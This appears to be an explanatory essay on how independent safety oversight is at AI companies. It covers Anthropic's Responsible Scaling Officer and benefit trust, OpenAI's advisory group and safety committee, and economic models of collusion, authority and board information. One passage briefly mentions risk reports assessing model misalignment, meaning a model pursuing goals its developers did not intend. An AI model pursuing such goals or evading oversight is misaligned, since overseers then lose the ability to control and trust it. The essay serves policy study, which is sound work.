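# The independence of safety oversight inside AI companies: scaling officers, benefit trusts and parent-company boards

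## Who makes safety decisions at an AI company, and what independence means

Safety oversight inside an AI company means checking whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. Several companies have given this work to particular people and bodies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and a trust that elects most of its directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has an internal advisory group, and the nonprofit that controls the company has a safety committee on its board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board sits above it. People disagree about whether any of these people or bodies could stop a launch that the business wanted. Much of the disagreement is about independence, meaning whether the people who check a decision depend on the people who make it for their jobs, pay or information.

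Suppose a company has just trained its strongest model so far, and a rival will launch a competing one next week. The staff who test for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, have some results they can't explain and want three more weeks, while the sales team wants to launch on Monday. Both have a point. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told TIME that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, and that more testing gives researchers more confidence that a launch is safe. He said the two are "at least theoretically in tension."

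### How the decision travels up the company

The safety team has the evidence but usually not the decision, so it writes up its results and sends them upward. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risk, internal experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for holes in it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the RSO, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Those two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. The board and the trust receive the report and the decision afterwards. (This is version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in early December.)

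Risk Reports come out every three to six months, though, so a launch on Monday could easily fall between two. The company must still publish a separate risk analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The RSO also has a standing duty to approve relevant deployment decisions.

At OpenAI the results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI (2025) describes as a "cross-functional body" that evaluates risks and safeguards. When OpenAI updated its safety rules, it explained that the SAG can recommend approving a deployment, evaluating it further or strengthening its protections. So the SAG could back the three-week delay. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee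 makes the final decision.

The board of directors, the small group with legal charge of the corporation, picks the chief executive, oversees that person's work and can fire them. It doesn't run the company day to day, and there is no general reason a release decision would reach it. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's prospectus did not appear to contain any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such decisions.

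Anthropic's policy does require higher approval for one kind of decision. Suppose the main argument for launching on Monday is that the rival's model will create the same dangers anyway, so one more model adds little risk. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. When it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so the rival's launch could change who decides.

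Boards often assign a subject such as audit or executive pay to a committee of a few directors, who can study it more closely than the full board can. Some committees only make recommendations to the board, while others can act on their own authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) started as the first kind. When the board formed it in May 2024, OpenAI announced that its first job was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards and then bring recommendations to the full board. The SSC has since gained authority of its own. Stokel-Walker describes an agreement with California's attorney general under which the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Fan and Nguyen argue in a law journal article that corporate law should require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

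### Whom the directors answer to

Directors owe fiduciary duties. Roughly, they must inform themselves and pay attention (the duty of care), and they must put the corporation's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). In an ordinary corporation, as Anthropic pointed out in its 2023 announcement of the trust, only the stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock. A director who votes for three more weeks of testing is therefore spending the money of the only people who can remove that director.

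This is partly different in a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into the company's charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware PBCs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

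A PBC director can therefore vote for the delay without failing in their duties, even if it loses the company some revenue. It is much less clear that anyone could force a reluctant director to vote that way. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that PBC status gives directors latitude but does not make them directly accountable to the public or give them a reason to care about the public's interests.

Anthropic and OpenAI both depart from the usual arrangement, in which shareholders elect the directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. A company of the co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on the other three. At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company. Whoever chooses the directors is at the top of the chain of authority but furthest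 from the test results.

### Three lines

Banks and many other large companies use an older system for overseeing risk, called the three lines, so that nobody judges their own work. The teams that make and sell the product are responsible for keeping its risks within limits. A separate risk and compliance function, which at a bank answers to a chief risk officer (CRO), helps set those limits and challenges the business teams when they stretch them. Internal audit checks both groups, and it normally reports to the board so that management can't hide its findings.

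AI companies fit this pattern loosely. The researchers and product managers who want to launch on Monday are the business teams, and the RSO and the SAG look most like a risk function. But safety researchers often build a safeguard and then help judge whether it works, so they fill both roles. The closest thing to an audit in Anthropic's policy is a regular internal review plus an outside review about once a year. The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved the launch without assessing whether their decision was correct.

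Safety staff who work alongside researchers hear about a new model early, when it is still easy to change. When OpenAI reorganised its research, safety and policy teams in 2024, it gave stronger collaboration as the reason. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company went further in July 2026 and merged safety and research under a new vice president role. The drawback is that the same executive now answers for both. If researchers want to release a model on Monday and safety staff want to wait three weeks, the executive who decides between them has a stake in shipping, and the people above may never learn of the disagreement.

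### Signs of seniority, independence and resources

Three properties decide how well an overseer can resist this kind of pressure, and an outsider can look for signs of each.

Seniority means rank and access. The signs are whom the officer reports to, whether the officer is in the room when executives set the launch date, and whether the officer meets the board without management. The private meeting matters because if only the chief executive briefs the directors, they will hear about the three-week request in the chief executive's words or not at all. Anthropic's RSO is very senior by one of these signs, since the RSO decides jointly with the chief executive. The policy doesn't specify whom the RSO reports to or provide for private meetings with the board.

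Independence means freedom from the people under scrutiny. The signs of it are who appoints, pays and can remove the overseer, and whether the overseer makes money if the launch goes ahead. These signs can change. OpenAI's SSC, for example, originally included Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to oversee. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Altman was off the committee by September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

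Most real cases are more mixed. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026) and choose their own successors. But the company picked the first trustees, and the trustees must consult its directors and chief executive about new ones. These details come from *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside lawyers. They present the one-year terms as a way for trustees to keep re-evaluating each other. That seems right, but short terms also make it easy to drop a trustee who has become inconvenient. Anthropic's policy has no rule on who appoints or removes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO).

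Resources are the money, staff, computing power and information that an overseer can use without asking the people it checks. The things to check are who sets the overseer's budget and headcount, whether it has enough computing power to run its own tests, and whether it can demand documents or hire outside experts. In the example, a safety team that has to borrow computing time from the product team has already lost much of its three weeks. Morley and colleagues write that Anthropic's trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but that the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect confidential customer information.

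Outsiders can struggle to establish whether a safety team even exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

An overseer can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a trustee who has no shares and no boss may know only what management includes in briefings, and a head of safety who talks to the chief executive every day may have only four staff.

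### A ladder of powers

Oversight bodies also differ in what they can do once they have an opinion. From weakest to strongest, they may have:

1. Information: the body learns of the decision and sees the evidence behind it.
2. Advice: it makes a recommendation, which the people who decide are free to reject.
3. Delay: it can hold up a launch for a fixed time, or until the company runs more tests.
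4. Veto: it can stop the launch, and management can't overrule it.
5. Replacement: it can remove the people who decide and put others in their place.

OpenAI's SAG has advice. The other bodies stand higher:

- Anthropic's RSO has something close to a veto, because the policy calls for the RSO's approval as well as the chief executive's, but it has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.
- The Trust has replacement, through its power over a majority of the board, while on most individual releases it has only information.
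- A parent-board committee has whatever powers the parent's board or an outside agreement gives it, and in the case of OpenAI's SSC that includes a veto.

The ladder ranks these powers by how much management stands to lose, which is different from how useful they are in a given decision. To stop the launch in the example, Anthropic's trustees would have to remove directors and elect new ones, who would have to overrule or fire the chief executive. The rival would have launched long before then. The power to replace directors works better as a threat, since a chief executive who expects to answer to new directors next year may grant the three weeks now. The threat's credibility depends on whether anyone can overrule the trustees, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together do so.

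All of this describes formal authority, the right to decide under a charter, contract or policy. Real authority is actual influence over the decision, and it depends on information, standing and the consequences of objecting. Economists have modelled the gap between the two, and OpenAI provided an example in November 2023. Its board used its power of replacement to fire Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors behind the firing were leaving. The episode is fairly strong evidence that a board can hold the top power on the ladder and still be unable to enforce its decision. It is weak evidence about how a safety veto would fare, because an independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety.

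An advisory group can also have more real authority than its charter gives it, as when the chief executive has never rejected its advice. This is a reason to look at conduct as well as documents. Christiano (2026) took a similar view on joining the SSC, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

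What employees risk by objecting is the hardest part to see from outside. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote an open letter to the SSC and the SAG. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the company's handling of their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may well have had its reasons. But the warning matters for oversight whoever was right about the dismissals, because a committee can use its veto only on problems that somebody further down was willing to report.

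## The theory: how independence helps an overseer and what it costs

Three economic models that long predate AI companies' safety teams explain much of what independence can and can't do for an overseer. In each, economists set out what each person knows, wants and can do, then work out how self-interested people would behave. The models concern supervisors who gain from staying silent, superiors who have authority but lack knowledge, and chief executives who tell strict boards less. All three describe organisations in general, so some of their assumptions fit an AI company badly.

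### Supervisors who gain from silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal article 1986) models an owner, a supervisor and a worker. Output depends on the worker's productivity and effort. The owner sees only the output, so a very productive worker can make less effort and pass for a mediocre one. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the worker's real productivity and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but can't forge it, so the only possible lie is to claim to have found nothing, and the worker may be willing to pay the supervisor to tell it.

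Let s be the supervisor's pay and u the worker's payoff, each of which depends on whether the supervisor reports or stays silent. The supervisor reports honestly if

s(report) − s(silent) ≥ u(silent) − u(report)

The supervisor's reward for reporting must be at least as large as the worker's loss from the report. Otherwise the worker can bribe the supervisor to stay silent, and both end up better off. The owner's best response is to pay the supervisor enough that no bribe is worth offering. This keeps reports honest, but supervision costs more than it would with an incorruptible supervisor.

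In an AI company, the worker could be a head of product and the supervisor a safety officer. Suppose the officer has found that a new model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and the head of product wants to launch it on Monday. The bribe could be money, a promotion, a few more staff or staying on good terms. If the officer owns shares that will rise after the launch, s(silent) is already high, so nobody needs to offer a bribe.

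Independence in pay and career removes the officer's gain from silence. A company can also reduce what managers gain from that silence, for instance by not tying the head of product's bonus to the launch date. Punishing managers more harshly for hidden problems is risky. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, show that a bigger punishment raises the bribe a manager may offer the auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. They compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude, and find that the best contract may use external auditors at random. The assumption that external auditors never collude is generous when applied to an outside evaluator who hopes to be hired again next year.

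Collusion can also start before anyone has found anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, model a deal in which the supervisor takes a payment to stop looking. Such a deal is harder to catch, because there is no hidden report to discover later. At an AI company, a safety lead might collude in this way by agreeing that another round of tests isn't necessary.

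### Authority without knowledge

An honest overseer can still fail through ignorance. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who can always overrule a subordinate, as a board can overrule a chief executive. The two can choose one of several projects, or none, and at first all the projects look alike. The superior's preferred project would earn the superior B. The subordinate's preferred project would give the subordinate a private benefit b, such as an easier job or a better career. If the subordinate's preferred project goes ahead, the superior gets only a fraction α of B on average, so a high α means the two mostly want the same thing.

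Both can work at finding out which project is which. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks their own favourite, while an uninformed one approves whatever the subordinate proposes, since a fraction of B beats nothing. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

(1 − E) × e

which is the chance that the superior doesn't know and the subordinate does. If a board has a 20% chance of working out a decision for itself and management has a 90% chance, the board approves management's proposal on trust 72% of the time. It does so even though it could legally overrule every one of those proposals.

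The superior looks harder until (1 − αe)B = g′(E), where the left side is the benefit of looking slightly harder and the right side is the added burden. The benefit grows with the stakes and shrinks when the subordinate is well informed and wants similar things. A board that trusts its chief executive will therefore check less, which is sensible as long as the trust is deserved.

By the same reasoning, an advisory body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can gain real authority. If the chief executive has no time to form a separate view of the test results, the group's recommendation may settle the question.

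In the basic model, approving on trust makes sense only because the subordinate's project never leaves the superior worse off on average. That is a poor assumption for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. Aghion and Tirole deal with harmful projects in a footnote. If the subordinate can produce evidence that the superior can verify, an uninformed superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled out the harmful project. This footnote is arguably more important for safety oversight than the main result, because it means an overseer with a veto doesn't have to know more than management, provided it insists on proof and can recognise it.

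Checking also discourages the subordinate, whose effort follows (1 − E)b = g′(e), where g′(e) is now the added burden on the subordinate of trying slightly harder. When the superior is more likely to step in, the subordinate gains less from finding good projects and so tries less. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, and more checking improves behaviour. Safety work includes both kinds of task. Checking whether a team ran the required tests is ordinary monitoring, and more of it should help. Searching for dangers that nobody has listed depends on initiative, and researchers who expect the committee to redo everything may search less.

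Time pressure shifts real authority to subordinates. In another version of the model, the superior can investigate only after the proposal arrives, and every day of investigation delays the profit. The shorter the product's commercial life, the sooner the superior stops investigating and approves. If α is high enough, the superior doesn't check at all. So directors who first see the test results on Friday will probably approve a Monday launch, whatever their charter allows.

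Competition can create that pressure for a whole industry at once. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2019) models trading firms that compete for the same limited opportunity and decide beforehand whether to run a risk check that takes a fixed amount of time. Past a certain level of time pressure, each firm does better without the check. But a firm that drops it trades faster, which puts more pressure on the others, and eventually all of them may drop it and end up worse off. When competition is fierce enough, firms run the check in bad markets and drop it in booms, however valuable the information would be.

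AI launches resemble this only partly. A trader who arrives late may get nothing, while a company that launches three weeks late still has a model to sell, so the pressure to drop checks should be weaker, though it probably still exists. If so, giving one company's safety officer more independence won't fully solve the problem, because part of the pressure comes from other companies. Bouvard and Lee conclude that their analysis supports mandatory standards for the quality of risk management.

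### Boards that chief executives avoid telling

In practice, a board gets most of its information from the chief executive, who can choose how much to share. The discussion so far has instead tied the overseer's knowledge to its own effort. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) studies a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but an informed board also monitors more closely and may step in.

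Their trade-off can be boiled down to one line. Let A be the value of better advice to the chief executive, L the chief executive's loss from being overruled, and p the extra chance of being overruled once the board is informed. The chief executive shares the information if

A > p × L

An independent board monitors more strictly, so it is more likely to overrule the chief executive. Suppose the chief executive counts the board's advice as a gain of 2 and being overruled as a loss of 10. The chief executive will then share information only if doing so raises the chance of being overruled by less than 20 percentage points. A stricter board would not get the information, so Adams and Ferreira conclude that a management-friendly board can be the best choice for shareholders.

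Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result with a different model. In it, a subordinate who could make the superior's investigation easier does so only if β > e, where β is the share of b that the subordinate still gets when the superior's favourite project goes ahead, and e is again the subordinate's chance of being informed. A subordinate who is likely to be informed, and who expects to do badly under an informed superior, would therefore prefer that the superior stayed uninformed.

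How much this weakens the case for independent safety oversight depends on A. A chief executive may want a board's advice on strategy or hiring, but a safety committee that can only say yes or no offers very little in return for information. A is then close to zero, and management would volunteer almost nothing even to a mild committee. Such a committee needs information that management can't withhold, such as mandatory reports, direct contact with safety staff or tests of its own. Mandatory reports help only partly, because whoever writes them can still put a worrying result where readers are likely to miss it.

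Another possible remedy is to give the two jobs to separate bodies. Adams and Ferreira use their model to compare companies with one board and companies with two. OpenAI partly separates the jobs, with the SAG as adviser and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as monitor. But if staff expect everything they tell the advisers to reach the committee, they have the same reason to withhold information from both.

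### A worked example

Overseers can fail at several points. Stulz (2022), in *Risk Management Failures*, separates cases where risk managers misjudged a risk from cases where they failed to communicate it, and both from reasonable decisions that happened to end in losses. Following that distinction, call a decision dangerous if a well-informed person would have objected at the time, whatever happened later. An overseer stops it only by seeing the problem, speaking up and being heeded:

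share stopped = chance of seeing × chance of speaking up × chance of being heeded

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real company. The insider is a safety lead who works alongside the researchers, hears about most problems, worries about the consequences of objecting and can only advise. The outsider is a committee member with a secure position and a near-veto who relies on briefings.

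| Overseer | Seeing | Speaking up | Being heeded | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 24% |
| Outsider | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 26% |
| Outsider with better resources | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 43% |

The insider and the outsider do about equally well for opposite reasons. Because the chances multiply, the easiest way to raise the total is usually to raise the lowest one. Making the outsider more independent could at most raise its chance of speaking up from 0.95 to 1, which would bring the total to 27%. Giving the outsider staff, computing power and a right to documents would raise its chance of seeing from 0.3 to 0.5 and add about 17 percentage points to the current total. For the insider, job protection that raised the chance of speaking up from 0.5 to 0.8 would bring the total to 38%, while more computing power would do little.

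Resources mainly affect what an overseer sees, and independence mainly affects whether the overseer speaks up. Seniority mostly affects whether others listen, although a senior officer who attends launch meetings will also see more. Formal powers also affect whether others listen.

### Where the simple product misleads

The formula gives the wrong answer if someone changes one number and wrongly assumes the others will stay the same. Suppose the committee gains its better resources and management responds by putting less in writing, so that the chance of seeing a problem falls to 0.25. The outsider now stops 21% of dangerous decisions, fewer than the insider. If the other two numbers don't change, the outsider has to see at least 28% of the problems to match the insider, which is only slightly less than the original outsider saw.

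Averages can also hide which decisions get through. Suppose half of the dangerous decisions are minor for the business and half are major. An insider who speaks up about 90% of the minor ones and 10% of the major ones still averages 0.5 and still stops 24% of dangerous decisions overall. But that total combines 43% of the minor decisions with only 5% of the major ones, which are likely to include the launches most worth stopping.

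Management's reaction to an independent overseer can also help the overseer. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, in *Financial Risk Management*, model a trader who picks an investment and a risk manager who can reject it. Both see the same public signal about which of two assets is likely to pay off. The trader's bonus grows with big gains but doesn't shrink with losses, so the trader tends to prefer the riskier asset even when the signal points to the safer one. The risk manager has no such bias and is more likely to reject an asset that goes against the signal. A trader who expects this will often propose the safer asset.

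In this model, the risk manager helps despite knowing no more about the assets than the trader does. The product misses that benefit because it counts only the dangerous proposals that somebody stopped, not the ones that nobody made.

Landier and colleagues find that the deterrence weakens when the trader's pay rewards big gains more strongly, when the risk manager shares in those gains, and when the risky asset becomes riskier. Even a risk manager on flat pay can lose influence if the trader has enough to gain. Deterrence can also break down when traders can offer risk managers attractive jobs in exchange for lax supervision. An AI company with a large launch bonus and a safety officer who hopes to run a product team would have several of these problems at once.

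The formula also ignores false alarms. An overseer who objected to every launch would score 100% if management always obeyed, but would be useless. In practice, management would probably soon stop listening, so the chance of being heeded depends partly on how often the overseer has been wrong before.

### A trusted insider or an independent outsider?

Supporters of insiders can point out that safety decisions depend on details that a committee meeting four times a year will never see. Researchers mention odd test results to the colleague at the next desk long before they write them up. They also talk more freely to someone who wants the project to succeed. An insider who has helped ten launches go well has credibility when objecting to the eleventh. Making that person more independent could remove all these advantages. Researchers would speak more carefully, and the overseer would be willing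 to object but would hear about far fewer problems.

Supporters of outsiders can reply that an insider's good information is worth little if the insider doesn't pass it on. When an insider decides not to raise a problem, nobody above learns of it, so the company can't tell whether an insider who reports few problems has found few or is withholding some. An outsider's ignorance is at least visible, and money and access rights can reduce it. An outsider with a veto can even treat ignorance as a reason to refuse approval until management provides proof. An insider's dependence is harder to fix, because it comes from the same friendships, shares and hopes of promotion that make the insider trusted.

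Both arguments seem right, but about different situations. The case for the insider is strongest when management can easily hide what it knows and most of the danger lies in things nobody has thought to test. Outsiders do better when the tests are fixed, the results are hard to disguise, and a lot of money depends on the launch. A company can also have both kinds of overseer. If the insider and the poorly resourced outsider in the table worked separately and their misses were unrelated, together they would stop about 43% of dangerous decisions, as many as the well-resourced outsider alone. Their misses are probably related, since both will miss a result that management hides well, so the true figure would be lower.

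### Predictions that evidence could test

These ideas are hard to test. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that subordinates avoid making proposals they expect to be rejected. A committee that has never blocked a launch might be powerless, or so effective that nobody brings it a bad one. Companies also choose their own overseers. In their survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach stress that a board's make-up and its actions influence each other, so a cautious company may both appoint independent directors and take fewer risks, without the directors having reduced the risk-taking. Experiments that assign overseers at random, as some have done with auditors, avoid this problem.

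With those cautions, the models make predictions that could turn out to be false:

1. Overseers whose pay or next job depends on the people they check will report fewer of the problems they find, and the gap will be widest where the most money is at stake.
2. Independence will help most where overseers can get information without management's cooperation. Where they can't, more independent boards will do no better than friendly ones, or will do worse.
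3. When deadlines are short and markets are booming, overseers will approve more and investigate less, even if their formal powers stay the same.
4. Raising the rewards for launching or trading will weaken a risk officer whose own pay and powers haven't changed.
5. A credible veto will change what managers propose, so its effect will show up in the risks a company takes more than in the number of vetoes.

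## Responsible scaling officers and internal advisory groups: what company policies let them decide

An overseer inside a company usually hears more than an outsider but finds it harder to object, so the powers attached to the post matter a lot. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out the duties of one such overseer, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The post dates from the company's first policy in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists it among the commitments that carried over into versions 2.0 to 2.2. Anthropic also kept the post when it rewrote the policy in February 2026 and loosened its commitment to pause development.

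### What the Responsible Scaling Officer decides

The policy gives the RSO six duties and leaves room for others:

1. proposing changes to the policy when it needs them
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the company's risk assessments
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources
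5. receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
6. making judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies

An officer who approves deployment decisions could stop an imminent launch. The power to review contracts may matter almost as much. Safety teams often face commercial pressure because someone has already made a promise to a customer, and an officer who reads the contract before anyone signs it can object when it is still easier to do so.

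The policy gives the RSO a duty to oversee resources, but no budget and no right to take staff or computing time from another team. An RSO who thinks the testers need more chips presumably has to persuade whoever controls the chips.

Interpreting the policy may be the largest power, because whoever decides what counts as meeting a threshold also decides when the duties attached to it begin. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one, so if effective computing power (raw computing power combined with better methods) ordinarily grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. This can't be measured directly. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and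 again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The RSO and the chief executive also propose changes to the rules, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is defensible in a field that moves this fast, and some of the changes gave the Trust more say. But an officer who can propose new rules as well as enforce existing ones could mistake a breach for a sign that the rule is outdated.

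Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) explicitly let the RSO order a full assessment of a model even when the policy didn't require one. It required one only if the model was well ahead of the last fully assessed model, by four times the effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. The current policy relies on regular Risk Reports, and the six duties it lists for the RSO don't include this power. Because the list is open-ended, an RSO might still claim the power, but an explicit right would be harder to refuse.

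The policy is also voluntary. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal deployments, meaning the company's own use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both the framework and the rewritten scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an RSO who objects to an internal deployment has to rely mainly on the scaling policy, which the board can amend.

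### How a Risk Report gets approved

The Risk Reports record the RSO's approval. They cover every model Anthropic has released to the public and some it hasn't, including any it uses for large-scale autonomous research.

Experts inside the company write the first draft of the report. For each threat, such as biological weapons, they set out the test results and safeguards and assess the risk that remains. They must also explain whether the benefits of the models justify the risks. An RSO who approves the report therefore also approves a claim about benefits, and the business case enters the decision through that claim.

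Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section for Claude's review of the assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

The internal criticism goes with the report, first to the chief executive and the RSO and then to the board and the Trust. This is a sensible protection against the problem Adams and Ferreira described, in which a chief executive tells a strict board less, because directors can read both the criticism and management's response. But it works only for written objections, and directors normally see them after the decision. The exception is a report that relies heavily on marginal risk, which the board and the Trust must approve.

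External reviewers may receive the report even later than the directors. In a full external review, Anthropic sends them the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. If a report describes the company's models as of 1 March and the directors receive it on 25 March, the reviewers might get it on 1 April and publish their comments on 1 May, two months after the date the report describes. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust review the report, and may eventually require it.

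Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for an outside researcher to judge the conclusions. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare a report too heavily redacted, so none of them can block that finding alone. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

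*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a document that Anthropic filed on 10 November for its share offering, in which the company announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document describing that model's tests) that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is going.

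However, review is compulsory only when an individual model crosses the threshold. On a strict reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold as a company without being required to have a full external review. That would be an odd policy, and Anthropic may well interpret the requirement more broadly. The Trust can also request a review whether or not any model has crossed the threshold.

### Who checks the officer

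Employees can report suspected violations of the policy, anonymously if they like. In the 2025 version, Anthropic described a process for sending anonymous reports to the RSO. Staff can now choose from more than one recipient, including an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. In March 2026 Anthropic also announced a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation, which should make it easier to raise doubts that may prove unfounded.

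The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones. This matters because directors who heard only about proven breaches would depend entirely on the investigators' judgment. When a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may choose whether to tell the public. The company also commits to protecting people who make reports from retaliation, and to avoiding non-disparagement agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

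An employee can easily use these channels to report a skipped test, but it is much harder to report a bad judgement call as a violation when the policy leaves that judgement to the RSO.

At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, which adds another check because they can object if the public version hides too much. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get it. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. Both reasons are plausible, but 200 readers whom the policy doesn't identify are a weaker check than nearly all staff.

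The yearly outside review of procedure is a further check. The company's own look back at its first year gives some idea of what a review like this can find. In 2024 Anthropic reported four shortfalls:

- It had finished its most recent evaluations three days late.
- It had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It had left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests.
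- It hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush, which may have been the right fix. But a procedural reviewer can spot a late test far more easily than a weak one, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

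### Why the post went to a co-founder

The first two people to hold the post were co-founders of Anthropic. Sam McCandlish held it for about a year while also serving as chief technology officer. In October 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would take over. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei co-wrote an influential 2020 paper on how language models improve with size, data and computing power, so both officers knew the technology about as well as anyone. As co-founders, they had a financial stake in the company. The founders also control the vote on the board seats that the Trust doesn't fill, so a founder in this post helps choose some of the directors who might have to overrule the RSO.

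The scaling policy leaves the RSO's appointment and removal open, has no rules on the officer's pay, and doesn't bar the officer from owning shares or holding a second job. Anthropic demands much more independence from external reviewers, who comment on decisions the officer makes. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their organisation. Those people also can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works at Anthropic.

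A chief science officer who serves as RSO helps to decide what the company builds and then approves the assessment of whether it is safe, so critics can fairly object that they are reviewing their own work. An officer whose shares rise after a launch also has a financial reason to stay silent, as in Tirole's model. Requiring the chief executive's approval as well adds less protection than it seems to. If both approvers are founders with similar stakes who have worked together for years, they will probably miss the same problems.

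The case for making a founder the responsible scaling officer is that few other people could do the job. An officer hired from outside would need months to learn which odd results matter, and busy researchers might work around someone they didn't respect. A founder can understand the results without a briefing. Founders are also hard to fire, which makes them more independent in one respect than a hired officer whom the chief executive can dismiss.

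In the illustrative numbers used earlier, a well-resourced outsider stops about 43% of dangerous decisions. Suppose a founder sees 80% of dangerous decisions coming and gets their way 90% of the time after objecting. The founder would match the outsider by objecting to about 60% of the dangerous decisions they foresee (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43). The worry is that the 40% they let pass wouldn't be a random sample and would include most of the launches on which the company's value depends. This worry grows once the shares trade publicly, because a delay can then lower the share price the same day.

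### OpenAI's advisory group and executives elsewhere

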